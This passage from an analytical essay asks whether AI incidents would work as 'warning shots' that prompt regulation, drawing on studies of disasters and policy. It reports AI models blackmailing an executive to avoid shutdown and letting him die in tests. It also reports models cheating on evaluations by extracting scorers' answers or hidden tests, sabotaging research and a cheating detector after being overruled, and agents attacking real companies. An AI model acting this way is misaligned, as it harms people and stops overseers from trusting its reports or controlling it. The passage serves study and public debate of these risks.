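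Others thought these successes were easier than they looked. Chemical weapons are not much use against a modern army. Manufacturers had good substitutes for CFCs. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the bomb away from smaller countries, and could pressure them. One participant remembered the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding that it is easy to ban things nobody much wants. AI is plainly not one of those things, but gain-of-function research ought to be, so its survival until 2026 is hard for optimists to explain.

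A defender of Soares replied that Soares had never claimed governments always fail. According to the defender, Soares thought AI would require governments to perform better than any ever had, and COVID-19 had been the best available chance to find out whether reformers could make that happen. This answers the Y2K counterexample, but it also means that the response to COVID-19 provides little evidence for Soares's argument. If the standard is higher than anything in history, a prompt ban on gain-of-function research in 2021 would not have met it either.

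A participant in Britain also disputed the claim that people had tried hard. They had found pandemic policy easy to influence during the crisis, and were disappointed only that so few people were working on it. They also pointed out that nobody had listed the campaigns that had supposedly failed.

### Blame and Three Mile Island

The LessWrong user lc thought a pandemic was the wrong comparison. lc wrote *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (2022) in reply to a tweet by the writer David Chapman, who had drawn much the same lesson from COVID-19 as Soares did. lc pointed instead to the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Activists had said for years that reactors were unsafe, and nuclear scientists had told them that a meltdown was impossible, until a reactor there partly melted down. Nobody could show that the accident had killed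 anyone, but according to lc, the regulation that followed made new American plants too expensive to build.

lc attributed the difference to blame, since a reactor has an owner but a pandemic looks like an act of nature. In lc's view, American gain-of-function labs escaped blame for COVID-19 because the virus had not come from one of them. lc expected a near shutdown of AI research if journalists could pin millions of deaths on a big technology company's AI lab.

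Three Mile Island is a weaker example than lc suggested. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident, because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. The accident did bring binding rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for most of a year, and in 1980 it began to require emergency plans for the area around each plant. But these rules applied to an industry that was already in trouble, so they are a poor guide to what would happen to one that is growing fast. A commenter added that the nuclear weapons programme was almost unaffected, though most of the protest had been about it. The equivalent for AI might be a ban on ordinary people buying powerful chips while the big labs carried on.

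lc's idea about blame has held up better than the example. American restrictions on gain-of-function research became a ban once people who blamed that research for COVID-19 were running the health agencies, much as lc's account would suggest.

lc did not expect the response to be a good one. The model was the reaction to September 11, which produced a Department of Homeland Security and bigger intelligence budgets, along with a war in the wrong country. When a commenter wrote that a warning shot would not suddenly turn a civilisation that was failing at AI alignment into one that handled it reasonably, lc agreed. lc and Soares disagreed about whether governments would act forcefully. Neither expected them to act well.

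### Focusing events

Political scientists have studied the same problem for decades. In 1984 John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem. In Kingdon's theory, policy changes when this attention coincides with a solution that somebody has already worked out and a favourable political mood, neither of which the disaster supplies.

Thomas Birkland made the idea precise enough to test. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a particular place or group, or shows that such harm is possible, and the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. He called these events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much effect one will have. In *After Disaster*, he compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found both successes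 and failures.

COVID-19 fits this definition badly. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, a study that Birkland co-wrote, found that it clearly met only the condition about harm. It was rare, but it was not sudden in the way that an earthquake is. It spread across the whole world, and American officials knew about it at least a week before most of the public. It did capture attention. In the study's model, each additional 1.7 million cases worldwide in a quarter went with an increase of almost 70% in mentions of emerging diseases in the Congressional Record. (That figure reads the model's coefficient directly as a percentage. The usual conversion for such a model gives about a doubling.)

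Congress also passed eleven laws on COVID-19 between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. The laws paid for testing and treatment, supported businesses and households, and loosened the rules of existing programmes, but none tried to prevent another pandemic. The study covers only the first months of the crisis, when Congress had good reason to put relief first. Still, governments often respond to a disaster by giving more money to programmes they already have.

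DeLeo and colleagues say an event has more influence when it is sudden and severe, when there is a persuasive account of what went wrong, and when agencies have clear responsibility for the problem. Suddenness helps partly because officials can say that nobody saw the disaster coming. This fits lc's argument fairly well, since officials will find it easier to act when somebody else is blamed. Earlier research cited in the study also found that single events rarely make change possible and that experience has to build up over several, much as Kokotajlo had allowed for minor AI incidents.

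*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) found that neither the number of natural disasters nor the deaths, economic losses or people affected predicted improvements in disaster policy across 85 countries. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative. The study compared the number and severity of each country's disasters from 2007 to 2011 with the country's own long-run average. It measured how far policies had improved by 2011–2015 using the scores from 1 to 5 that governments gave themselves on 22 activities under a United Nations framework.

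Countries with similar experiences reported different amounts of improvement. Chile's economic losses were about five and a half times the 30-year average, and it reported the second-largest improvement of all. Japan's losses were more than three times the average, in a period that included the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear disaster, but it reported no change. The scores measure general disaster policy, so they can miss changes such as the new nuclear regulator Japan set up in 2012 and the stricter reactor rules it introduced the year after.

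### An oil spill and a school shooting

DeLeo and colleagues contrast the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which changed the law, with school shootings, which get enormous attention and usually do not.

On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation for years, but within 17 months of the spill it passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which made companies liable for more of the damage, required them to plan for spills and phased out single-hull tankers. It was clear what had happened and whose ship it was. Legislators also had proposals ready, and people who hope a disaster will persuade others tend to forget this part of Kingdon's theory.

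On December 14, 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The shooting was also sudden, and for most people far more shocking than an oil spill. Legislators had a proposal ready to extend background checks to more gun sales, but on April 17, 2013, it won only 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. New York and Connecticut tightened their own gun laws within months, but Congress did not. DeLeo and colleagues attribute such failures to conflict. When an issue already divides people bitterly, more attention brings out both sides, and each promotes its own account of the problem and the solution.

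Congress eventually passed a law that includes tougher checks on gun buyers under 21 in June 2022, nine and a half years after Sandy Hook and a month after another gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. The federal ban on funding for gain-of-function research came about six and a half years after COVID-19 reached the United States.

### Is there a base rate?

None of this research measures what share of disasters lead to rules that would prevent the next one. The figures from Nohrstedt and colleagues come closest. Every country in the sample had suffered natural disasters, and 74% of them reported better policies afterwards. But the countries with the worst disasters improved no more than the others, so much of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, and the 74% can't be treated as a success rate.

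Counting cases one by one can also mislead. People soon forget a near miss that changed nothing, so a list of the disasters they remember will make governments look more responsive than they are. The result also depends on the deadline. After 18 months, the Exxon Valdez counts as a warning that Congress heeded, while Sandy Hook and COVID-19 count as warnings that it ignored. Within ten years, all three led to some binding federal rule. Even when a rule follows, it is often unclear how much of the change the disaster caused, as with Three Mile Island. *Timescape of disaster risk governance in contemporary Japan* questions whether anyone can tie a legal change to a single event, when the causes of both may go back much further.

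The record of past disasters supports rough generalizations but not a percentage. A large disaster usually gets attention, and often money for recovery. It is much less certain to lead to rules that would prevent another one. Whether it does seems to depend less on how many people died than on blame, how divided people already are, and whether somebody has a proposal ready. Such rules can also take most of a decade, and many people worried about AI think we have less time than that.

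## Why an AI warning in particular might not be acted on

Blame, political division and the lack of a ready proposal can spoil the response to any disaster. People who expect AI warnings to fail also point to five problems more specific to AI. The public may get used to AI failures, or blame the wrong cause. Developers may train bad behaviour away without understanding it. The event may become a reason to build more AI, or governments may respond in ways that make things worse.

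Together, these mechanisms can explain almost any reaction. Someone who expects warnings to be ignored could explain government inaction by saying that people had got used to AI failures, and a strict law by saying that it was the wrong one. Each mechanism therefore needs an observation that would count against it.

### The Lemoine effect

In 2022 people ridiculed Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares named a mechanism after him in *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the 2025 online supplement to their book. They hold that every alarm about AI is "first raised too early, by the most easily alarmed person". In their account, others rightly dismiss the alarm because the technology does not yet justify it, and by the time it does, everyone has learned that the worry is silly.

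Their main example is machine consciousness. Science fiction had long treated a machine's claim to have feelings as a bright red line. But the first chatbots to make the claim did so after their developers had trained them to imitate people, so it proved very little. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think those models were conscious, but they are bothered that companies told later models to treat the question as open or to avoid raising it. This changed the models' answers without settling whether the models were conscious. They describe society as first crossing "a dull reddish-brown line", then getting used to ignoring it as it turns redder.

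Early evidence of misalignment often looks weak because researchers who want to find a failure before it hurts anyone have to contrive the conditions for it. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that models from several developers would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to its paper, *Agentic misalignment*, the researchers had deliberately left the models no other way to reach their goals, and knew of no such case in real use. A sceptic could reasonably dismiss the result for those reasons, and the public will usually first hear of a failure along with similar grounds for ignoring it.

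If people are becoming habituated to AI failures, they should react less each time a failure recurs, even when it is more serious than before. A reaction that grows with the failures would be evidence against habituation. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By September senators from both parties were demanding answers, as ABC News reported in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup Hugging Face* (2026). These senators had not become indifferent after more than three years of misbehaving chatbots.

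This was a fairly easy case, though. Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that it was far more severe than any misalignment incident on public record, including those of six months earlier. The Lemoine effect may still apply to failures that get worse in small steps, where it is most plausible.

### Blaming the wrong thing

In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines a misaligned AI that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this will minimise costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital reports a power cut, another reports a bad firmware update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation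 or lost interest, and some people have started debating end-of-life care.

In that story, people fail to see that an AI did it. Yudkowsky and Soares worry more about people who know AI was involved but draw the wrong lesson. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a terrorist uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon, and AI companies respond that the real danger was always AI in the wrong hands. If the terrorist had to trick the AI into helping, the companies can add that a smarter AI would have seen through the trick.

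The companies in this example have a point, because a terrorist's misuse of AI is only weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do of its own accord. The disaster would justify strict controls on biological information, and perhaps on AI models that can supply it, without showing that AI systems have dangerous aims. So some of what these writers call a failure to learn is a failure to draw a conclusion that the disaster alone doesn't support.

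Misattribution would be a poor explanation for inaction if the people with the most to lose from a diagnosis of misalignment accepted it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI described its agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Senator Josh Hawley cited warnings about existential risk to support an inquiry into the company, according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026).

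In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real companies during security tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. The first explanation was the more comfortable one, as Elmore would expect, but Anthropic corrected it publicly.

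### Training the behaviour away

Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI companies retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour is rare and never find out what went wrong inside it. They contrast this with NASA's response to the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers could trace the likely cause to damaged insulation on a wire near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They changed the design, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded.

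A company that has made a failure rare can truthfully report a large improvement, which gives legislators less reason to step in. Cotra says there may be no later warning as clear as the Hugging Face attack, partly because companies may "paper over" such problems.

Microsoft's response to Sydney is an early example of a shallow repair. The company changed Bing, but articles and screenshots about the threats stayed on the internet, where other developers collected them as training data. By August 2024, according to *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, people were reporting Sydney-like personas in several newer models. The most striking came from a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had not been further trained to act as a polite assistant.

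The strongest evidence against this mechanism would be a developer identifying the cause of a failure, removing it, and seeing the failure disappear even in situations the training had not covered. The blackmail research provides some of this evidence. Anthropic followed it up in Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues' *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), and now believes that the original cause was internet text portraying AI as evil and determined to survive, according to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*. If so, press coverage of one AI's threats may help train the next AI to make them. Although Anthropic reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, a wider search through other simulated workplaces found new failures, including agents that altered records or hid a change to a program's code.

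The 2026 security tests are closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of the biased reasoning and found no definitive cause, but extra alignment training did reduce the problem on a test that the training had not included. In a simulation based on the incidents, the worst model, Claude Mythos 5, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. That is progress, and a repair can work before anyone understands why. But 30% is still high, and without a known cause it is hard to predict where the harmful behaviour will show up next.

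### More AI as the answer

The bioweapon story has a second ending, in which the AI companies say they must hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2025, after attackers had used its coding agent to carry out most of a hacking operation. It asked why it should keep developing and releasing such models, and answered that the abilities that help attackers are also crucial for defence.

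Military uses may be even less likely to turn people against AI. Ukraine's General Staff credits ground robots with cutting casualties by up to 30%. Footage of an armed robot hunting a person could horrify viewers, but a country at war may conclude that it needs more robots. Rivalry between states also makes a backlash less likely. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators at a September 2026 hearing disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead.

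Whether this counts as ignoring a warning depends on what the warning was about. If criminals are using AI to find security holes, giving defenders the same tools first is a sensible response and might be enough. It is a much worse response to misalignment, because the defending AI may have the same fault as the attacking one. The mechanism would be much less plausible if a government restricted the development of a kind of AI that its own army or security services wanted. A ban on only those uses that nobody cared about would be little evidence against it.

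### Bensinger's list

Bensinger's 2022 discussion of warning shots includes a long list of ways in which a strong reaction could do harm. Several are about who would end up in the lead:

- The places that regulate most strictly may be home to the most careful developers, so new rules could slow them down more than the reckless ones.
- Bensinger thought the leading laboratory at the time, DeepMind, was unusually willing to think about AI risk, and expected any replacement to be worse.
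- A government might ban private development and build the technology itself, which Bensinger thought would probably go worse than leaving things as they were.

Other reasons are about how frightened people make decisions. A warning shot might correct people's level of fear but none of their other beliefs about AI. If they did not understand the problem beforehand, they would write rules for the wrong problem, and those rules might be hard to remove. Panic would also encourage wishful thinking and races between developers, and clumsy regulation could turn AI researchers against the whole subject of safety. Bensinger thought software was so hard to regulate that rules could only slow everything down indiscriminately. The event might simply convince people that AI is powerful and deserves far more investment.

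The list rests on a general argument that a good outcome requires many things to go right together, so a big random change is more likely to break one of them than to fix one. A commenter objected that a warning shot is hardly random, since people learn something specific about AI from it. Bensinger agreed that it was not random, but thought its effects could still be unpredictable.

Bensinger also offered some numbers, cautioning that they were very unreliable. In a scenario where AGI would otherwise arrive in 2050 with a 1% chance of going well, Bensinger gave a warning shot in 2023 an 85% chance of making no major difference, a 12% chance of making the situation a lot worse, and a 3% chance of making it a lot better.

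Those figures support the pessimism less than they seem to. A 1% chance can only fall by one percentage point, so even if "a lot worse" means falling to zero, the expected loss is 12% of one point, or 0.12 points. A 3% chance of rising from 1% to 5% would offset that with an expected gain of 0.12 points, and any larger improvement would make the warning shot helpful on average. Somebody this pessimistic about the default outcome therefore has little to lose from a warning shot. Bensinger accepted that people in a desperate enough position might have to gamble, but thought that was very different from expecting a good reaction.

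New rules would count against the backfire argument only if they bound careless developers at least as tightly as careful ones, and if legislators corrected them when they turned out badly. The American rules on gain-of-function research are a mixed precedent. They don't cover privately funded work, which is the kind of gap Bensinger feared, but the government has revised them several times, so a bad first attempt is not always permanent.

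### Grading a warning before it happens

The 2026 LessWrong post that argues for a halt to frontier AI development gives eight criteria for judging which possible events would lead to effective action. Seven concern the event itself, and the eighth concerns the politics around it. One case it works through is a cyberattack in which AI helps someone disrupt critical infrastructure, such as the water or power supply.

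| Criterion | What it requires | The cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible on current knowledge | Yes. Hackers have attacked power grids and a pipeline company before, and some now use AI agents. |
| Timely | It comes early enough for people to act | Probably, since today's agents are already capable enough to help. |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes. The case covers only attacks that disrupt a service people depend on. |
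| Sudden | The impact arrives within a short time | Doubtful. Attacks may get worse so gradually that no single one stands out. |
| Unexpected | It contradicts what observers had predicted | Doubtful. Experts and film-makers have predicted it for years. |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did | Fairly likely. |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Unlikely. They will probably want AI for defence. |
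| Response available | A workable policy exists, with well-placed advocates | Not graded, because it depends little on the event. |

An attack could still surprise people if the damage were exceptionally bad or the AI did much more of the work than anyone had thought possible. AI's role in an attack is easier to establish than its role in a pandemic would be, because even the origin of the virus may stay in dispute. When hackers breached nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed at which they changed their code was a clear sign that they had AI help. But investigators had not confirmed whether AI played any part in a cyberattack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026.

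The weakest assumption is that an attack using AI would turn the public against AI. It could also make AI defences more appealing. And a serious attack on infrastructure might well come from a hostile state during a wider crisis, in which case the public would be angry with that state and give little attention to the software it used.

This part of the reasoning applies to people who misuse AI. The post leaves AI systems that escape human control to future work, and such systems could score differently. If agents attack a company without being told to, people can blame only the developer, not a foreign enemy. Using more agents of the same kind as a defence also looks less attractive in that case.

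The framework's conclusion is pessimistic largely because it has so many conditions. If an event has happened and has, for illustration, a 70% chance of meeting each of the other seven conditions independently, it would meet all seven only about 8% of the time. The conditions aren't independent, since a sudden attack is also more likely to be visceral, so the true figure could be much higher. The post also treats every condition as necessary, but a very shocking event might succeed as a warning without being especially unexpected.

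### How warnings could still work

The same arithmetic looks more hopeful when there are many events. Ten independent events, each with an 8% chance of success, give about a 57% chance that at least one succeeds. This assumes that earlier events don't change the chance of later ones. If people get used to AI failures, later events have a smaller chance than the first. If evidence accumulates, they have a larger one, because somebody who dismissed the first case as a fluke finds it harder to dismiss the fifth. Both effects start from the same series of small failures, so nobody can tell from the number of incidents alone which is stronger.

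After a small failure, advocates can also ask governments to respond to something that has happened rather than to a forecast. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that governments tend to react to harm and are bad at acting on forecasts. The post quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that much more significant action might be justified one day but would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". An incident could supply that evidence, although Amodei did not specify how much would be enough. The post suggests that people decide in advance how they will respond, before panic and self-interest can influence them.

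Elmore argues that most of the preparation has to come before the event, because a warning works on people who already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. Elmore's own example is ChatGPT. Elmore had followed the debate about whether machines could ever master language and, after seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation, quit a job in another field and founded PauseAI US within months. Such preparation is compatible with the framework's requirement that a warning be unexpected, just as a patient can know exactly what a positive test result would mean and still be shocked to get one.

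Yudkowsky and Soares also allow for this. They note that some American officials wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before September 11 and used the attacks as an excuse. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way. The precedent is uncomfortable because it shows that prepared people can steer the response to a disaster in almost any direction.

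Preparation usually takes years. A participant in the discussion under Soares's *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) wrote that campaigners in other fields expect major legislation to take six to ten years, with many failures on the way. They gave the example of the 2022 law that lets Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, negotiate drug prices. An eight-year, $100 million campaign by the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures helped considerably to get it passed. On this view, a warning that seems to have changed nothing after a year may still have helped a campaign that succeeds years later.

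That is little comfort to anyone who expects AI to move faster. In August 2026 Cotra thought that frontier agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within six months. An eight-year campaign started then would finish too late, so the response would depend on what people had already prepared. At least one proposal appeared quickly. On July 23, the same month as the attack, members of the House unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

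## The visible failures of 2023 to early 2026

By July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, AI models had been misbehaving in public for more than three years. They had threatened users, cheated on tests, blackmailed fictional executives and deleted people's files. None of these models was close to being able to take over the world. If capable misaligned AIs hide their aims until they can win, we should have seen little except ordinary accidents.

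### Bing's threats and the five-turn limit

The threats to Marvin von Hagen and Seth Lazar came within weeks of the new Bing's launch in February 2023. Other users got only sulky replies. On learning that one user was a journalist, Bing replied that it felt "betrayed and angry", as Prakash (2023) reported in Fortune. The chatbot ran partly on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, according to Microsoft (2023).

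Nobody outside Microsoft could tell how often this happened, because the evidence consisted of screenshots and news stories. Microsoft's main repair was to limit early users to five turns per session and 50 a day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Its notice to them, *The new Bing & Edge*, did not mention threats. It justified the limits by repeating Microsoft's earlier explanation that long sessions could confuse the model, and by adding that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

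The limit ended most conversations before they could go wrong, without changing the model. Microsoft soon began to relax the limit. Users had eight turns per session by early March, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session*. On March 8, less than three weeks after Prakash's article, a Microsoft executive announced a limit of ten turns per session and 120 a day, in a post quoted by Digital Trends.

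No government is known to have acted on the threats. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, but over privacy and the lack of age checks. Regulators could evidently move fast against a chatbot when an existing law covered the problem, but none applied to a chatbot that threatened people.

Microsoft's explanation gives sceptics some support, since an AI with a settled aim shouldn't need a long conversation to reveal it. A program that continues text plausibly could easily start imitating a quarrel. But the explanation came from the company with the most to lose, and outsiders couldn't check it because they had no access to the model. Sydney-like personas were still appearing in other developers' models in August 2024. In early 2026 an AI agent went further than Bing and published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its work.

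### Cheating on tests

Researchers have measured reward hacking far better than they measured Bing's threats. An AI reward hacks when it gets a high score by means its developers did not intend. Some of the best early figures are in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI models can do on their own, had started to see implausibly high scores.

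In one task, o3, an OpenAI model, had to write a very fast piece of code. The scoring program had already calculated the correct answer to check o3's work. Instead of doing the calculation, o3's code searched the scoring program for that answer and returned it. The code also switched off a step that the scorer needed for accurate timing, so it seemed to finish almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

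An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on a broad set of software tasks. On a set of AI research tasks, the rate was more than 43 times as high, or about 30%, and on one of those tasks it cheated in every run. METR suggested that o3 cheated more on the research tasks because it could read the whole scoring program, which made the scorer easier to exploit and may have prompted it to cheat. METR's staff found the cheating by reading runs that had suspiciously high scores or that another AI model had flagged. On an older model, each of these two methods missed cases that the other caught, so the true rates may be much higher.

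Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. Even when the instructions said the work would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR thought o3 could probably tell that this scenario was contrived too. METR also pays people to attempt its tasks and rewards high scores. It knew of only one person who had cheated in a similar way, but people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

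Programs that learn by maximising a score have long found loopholes in the scoring, so sceptics can point out that none of this is new. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the overreach in later agent incidents had its roots in this older machine-learning problem. METR agreed that the behaviour was similar but saw an important difference. An early game-playing program had no representation of what its designers wanted, whereas o3 could say what the user wanted and still did something else. That counts as misalignment on any ordinary definition, although it doesn't require a secret plan. A model that had learned from thousands of training tasks to prioritise high scores would behave in much the same way.

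In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a model that learns to cheat can also start to misbehave in ways nobody trained into it. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks that they knew were easy to cheat on. After learning to cheat, the model also pretended to share its developers' aims, and when they asked it to help with a tool for detecting cheating, it sometimes sabotaged the tool. Ordinary safety training improved its behaviour in chat, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

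One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour did not follow. Anthropic began using this technique on Claude. The experiment shows that cheating can lead to worse behaviour, but because the researchers supplied the hints and picked the vulnerable tasks, it leaves open how often that happens in released models.

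OpenAI helped METR look for cheating by running METR's detector over the hidden reasoning from 2,752 of METR's past requests to o3 and giving METR 25 examples to check. No government is known to have reacted to the 2025 findings. This is unsurprising, because cheating on a coding test harms almost nobody.

A year later the cheating was bad enough to make METR's best-known measurement unreliable. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model, before its release, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on its standard agent software, though it gave no percentage. In one task the model's draft answers contained hidden code that would reveal the secret tests, and in another the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

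METR had been trying to estimate the model's time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
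|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. OpenAI also acknowledged in its safety report that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, according to R&D World. OpenAI still released the model on July 9, 2026, 13 days after METR published, if the date in Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed* is right. The Hugging Face attack later that month dominated the political debate, so nobody can say how governments would have responded to the cheating alone.

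METR itself found the misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because people had caught it. OpenAI had avoided training the model on its written reasoning, a practice that might have taught the model to hide its intentions there. OpenAI had also monitored the model's use inside the company and told METR about the incidents it found. METR inferred that OpenAI would probably also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

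### Blackmail at a fictional company

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published a test in which the model usually resorted to blackmail. In June it extended the test to 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. In one version, described by Futurism, the model plays an AI called Alex that can read a company's email. It learns from the messages that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Alex down later that day.

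*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. In a more extreme version, the models could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, and most did in at least one form of the test.

Anthropic called the lethal version "extremely contrived" and considered it even less likely than the blackmail one. But the blackmail test also left the models no harmless way to reach their goals, so a figure like 96% measures only how often a model turned to blackmail under those conditions in this particular story. It can't be used to estimate how often a model would do so in an office.

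The most interesting reaction from inside a government came within weeks, and it criticised the research. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI. It compared studies of AI scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers had loved their animals and collected striking anecdotes. Then one of them, Herbert Terrace, reviewed the recordings of his own chimpanzee and found that its trainers had been unknowingly prompting its signs.

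Summerfield and colleagues made a similar complaint about the blackmail test. A model told to pursue a goal at all costs, and then shown only one way to do it, may simply be following instructions. They suggested testing the same kind of conflict with a harmless cover story, such as contradictory advice about two desserts, where nobody would see the model's wavering as a threat to humanity. They also compared models to actors, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one.

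These criticisms are stronger against claims about how often models will scheme than against the claim that models can blackmail people, which the test did establish. The comparison with actors is also less reassuring than it seems, because a model playing a role can still have access to real people's email. Summerfield and colleagues said they wanted better evidence because they took the risk seriously.

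Anthropic's later research supports part of the sceptics' case. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude had treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and had behaved as AIs in such stories usually do. In a related test about sabotaging research, the same model misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. On this account, the blackmail came from a kind of role-play, which makes a long-hidden plan less likely. But a model that role-played this way with access to an executive's real email could still harm that executive.

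By October 2025 Anthropic had largely removed the behaviour. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released that month, has scored zero on the blackmail test. Anthropic's method matters more for the no-warning claim than the score does. It first trained a model on thousands of examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a person faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice, worked just as well and also improved behaviour on other tests.

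The training that closely resembled the tests lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour but not the rate on separate checks, so most of the problem remained and was harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 received some of this training. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic says it did not train later models on these scenarios, so their scores of zero are better evidence. It also says its checks cannot yet rule out that Claude would take catastrophic action on its own in some situation.

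Newer models have misbehaved in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) simulated an AI company where an AI research assistant objected to an experiment and its managers overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, secretly took an unauthorised action in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did so in 200 runs. Several of those ten did interfere with the experiment, but told the team. The old dispute about contrived settings applies here too, because Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, and the researchers had searched for scenarios likely to produce this sort of failure.

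Yudkowsky and Soares saw the public's reaction to early failures of this kind as proof that people were not taking warnings seriously. In *Will there be warning shots?* they recall that people argued around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. When such behaviour appeared, they write, humanity gave it "a collective shrug". They concede that the signs came in the least worrying way possible, from a small fraction of runs in artificial settings.

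### Counting screenshots

Real users' complaints avoid the problem of the artificial setting, but it is much harder to find out what happened. The most ambitious attempt to count these complaints is *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. The UK AI Security Institute funded it less than a year after the institute's own researchers had objected that the evidence for scheming came from artificial experiments.

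The researchers started with a keyword search of X, which found 3,391,950 posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap AI model filtered out about 95% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining 183,420 on a nine-point scale, and 895 got at least 5. After merging reports of the same event, the researchers had 698 incidents.

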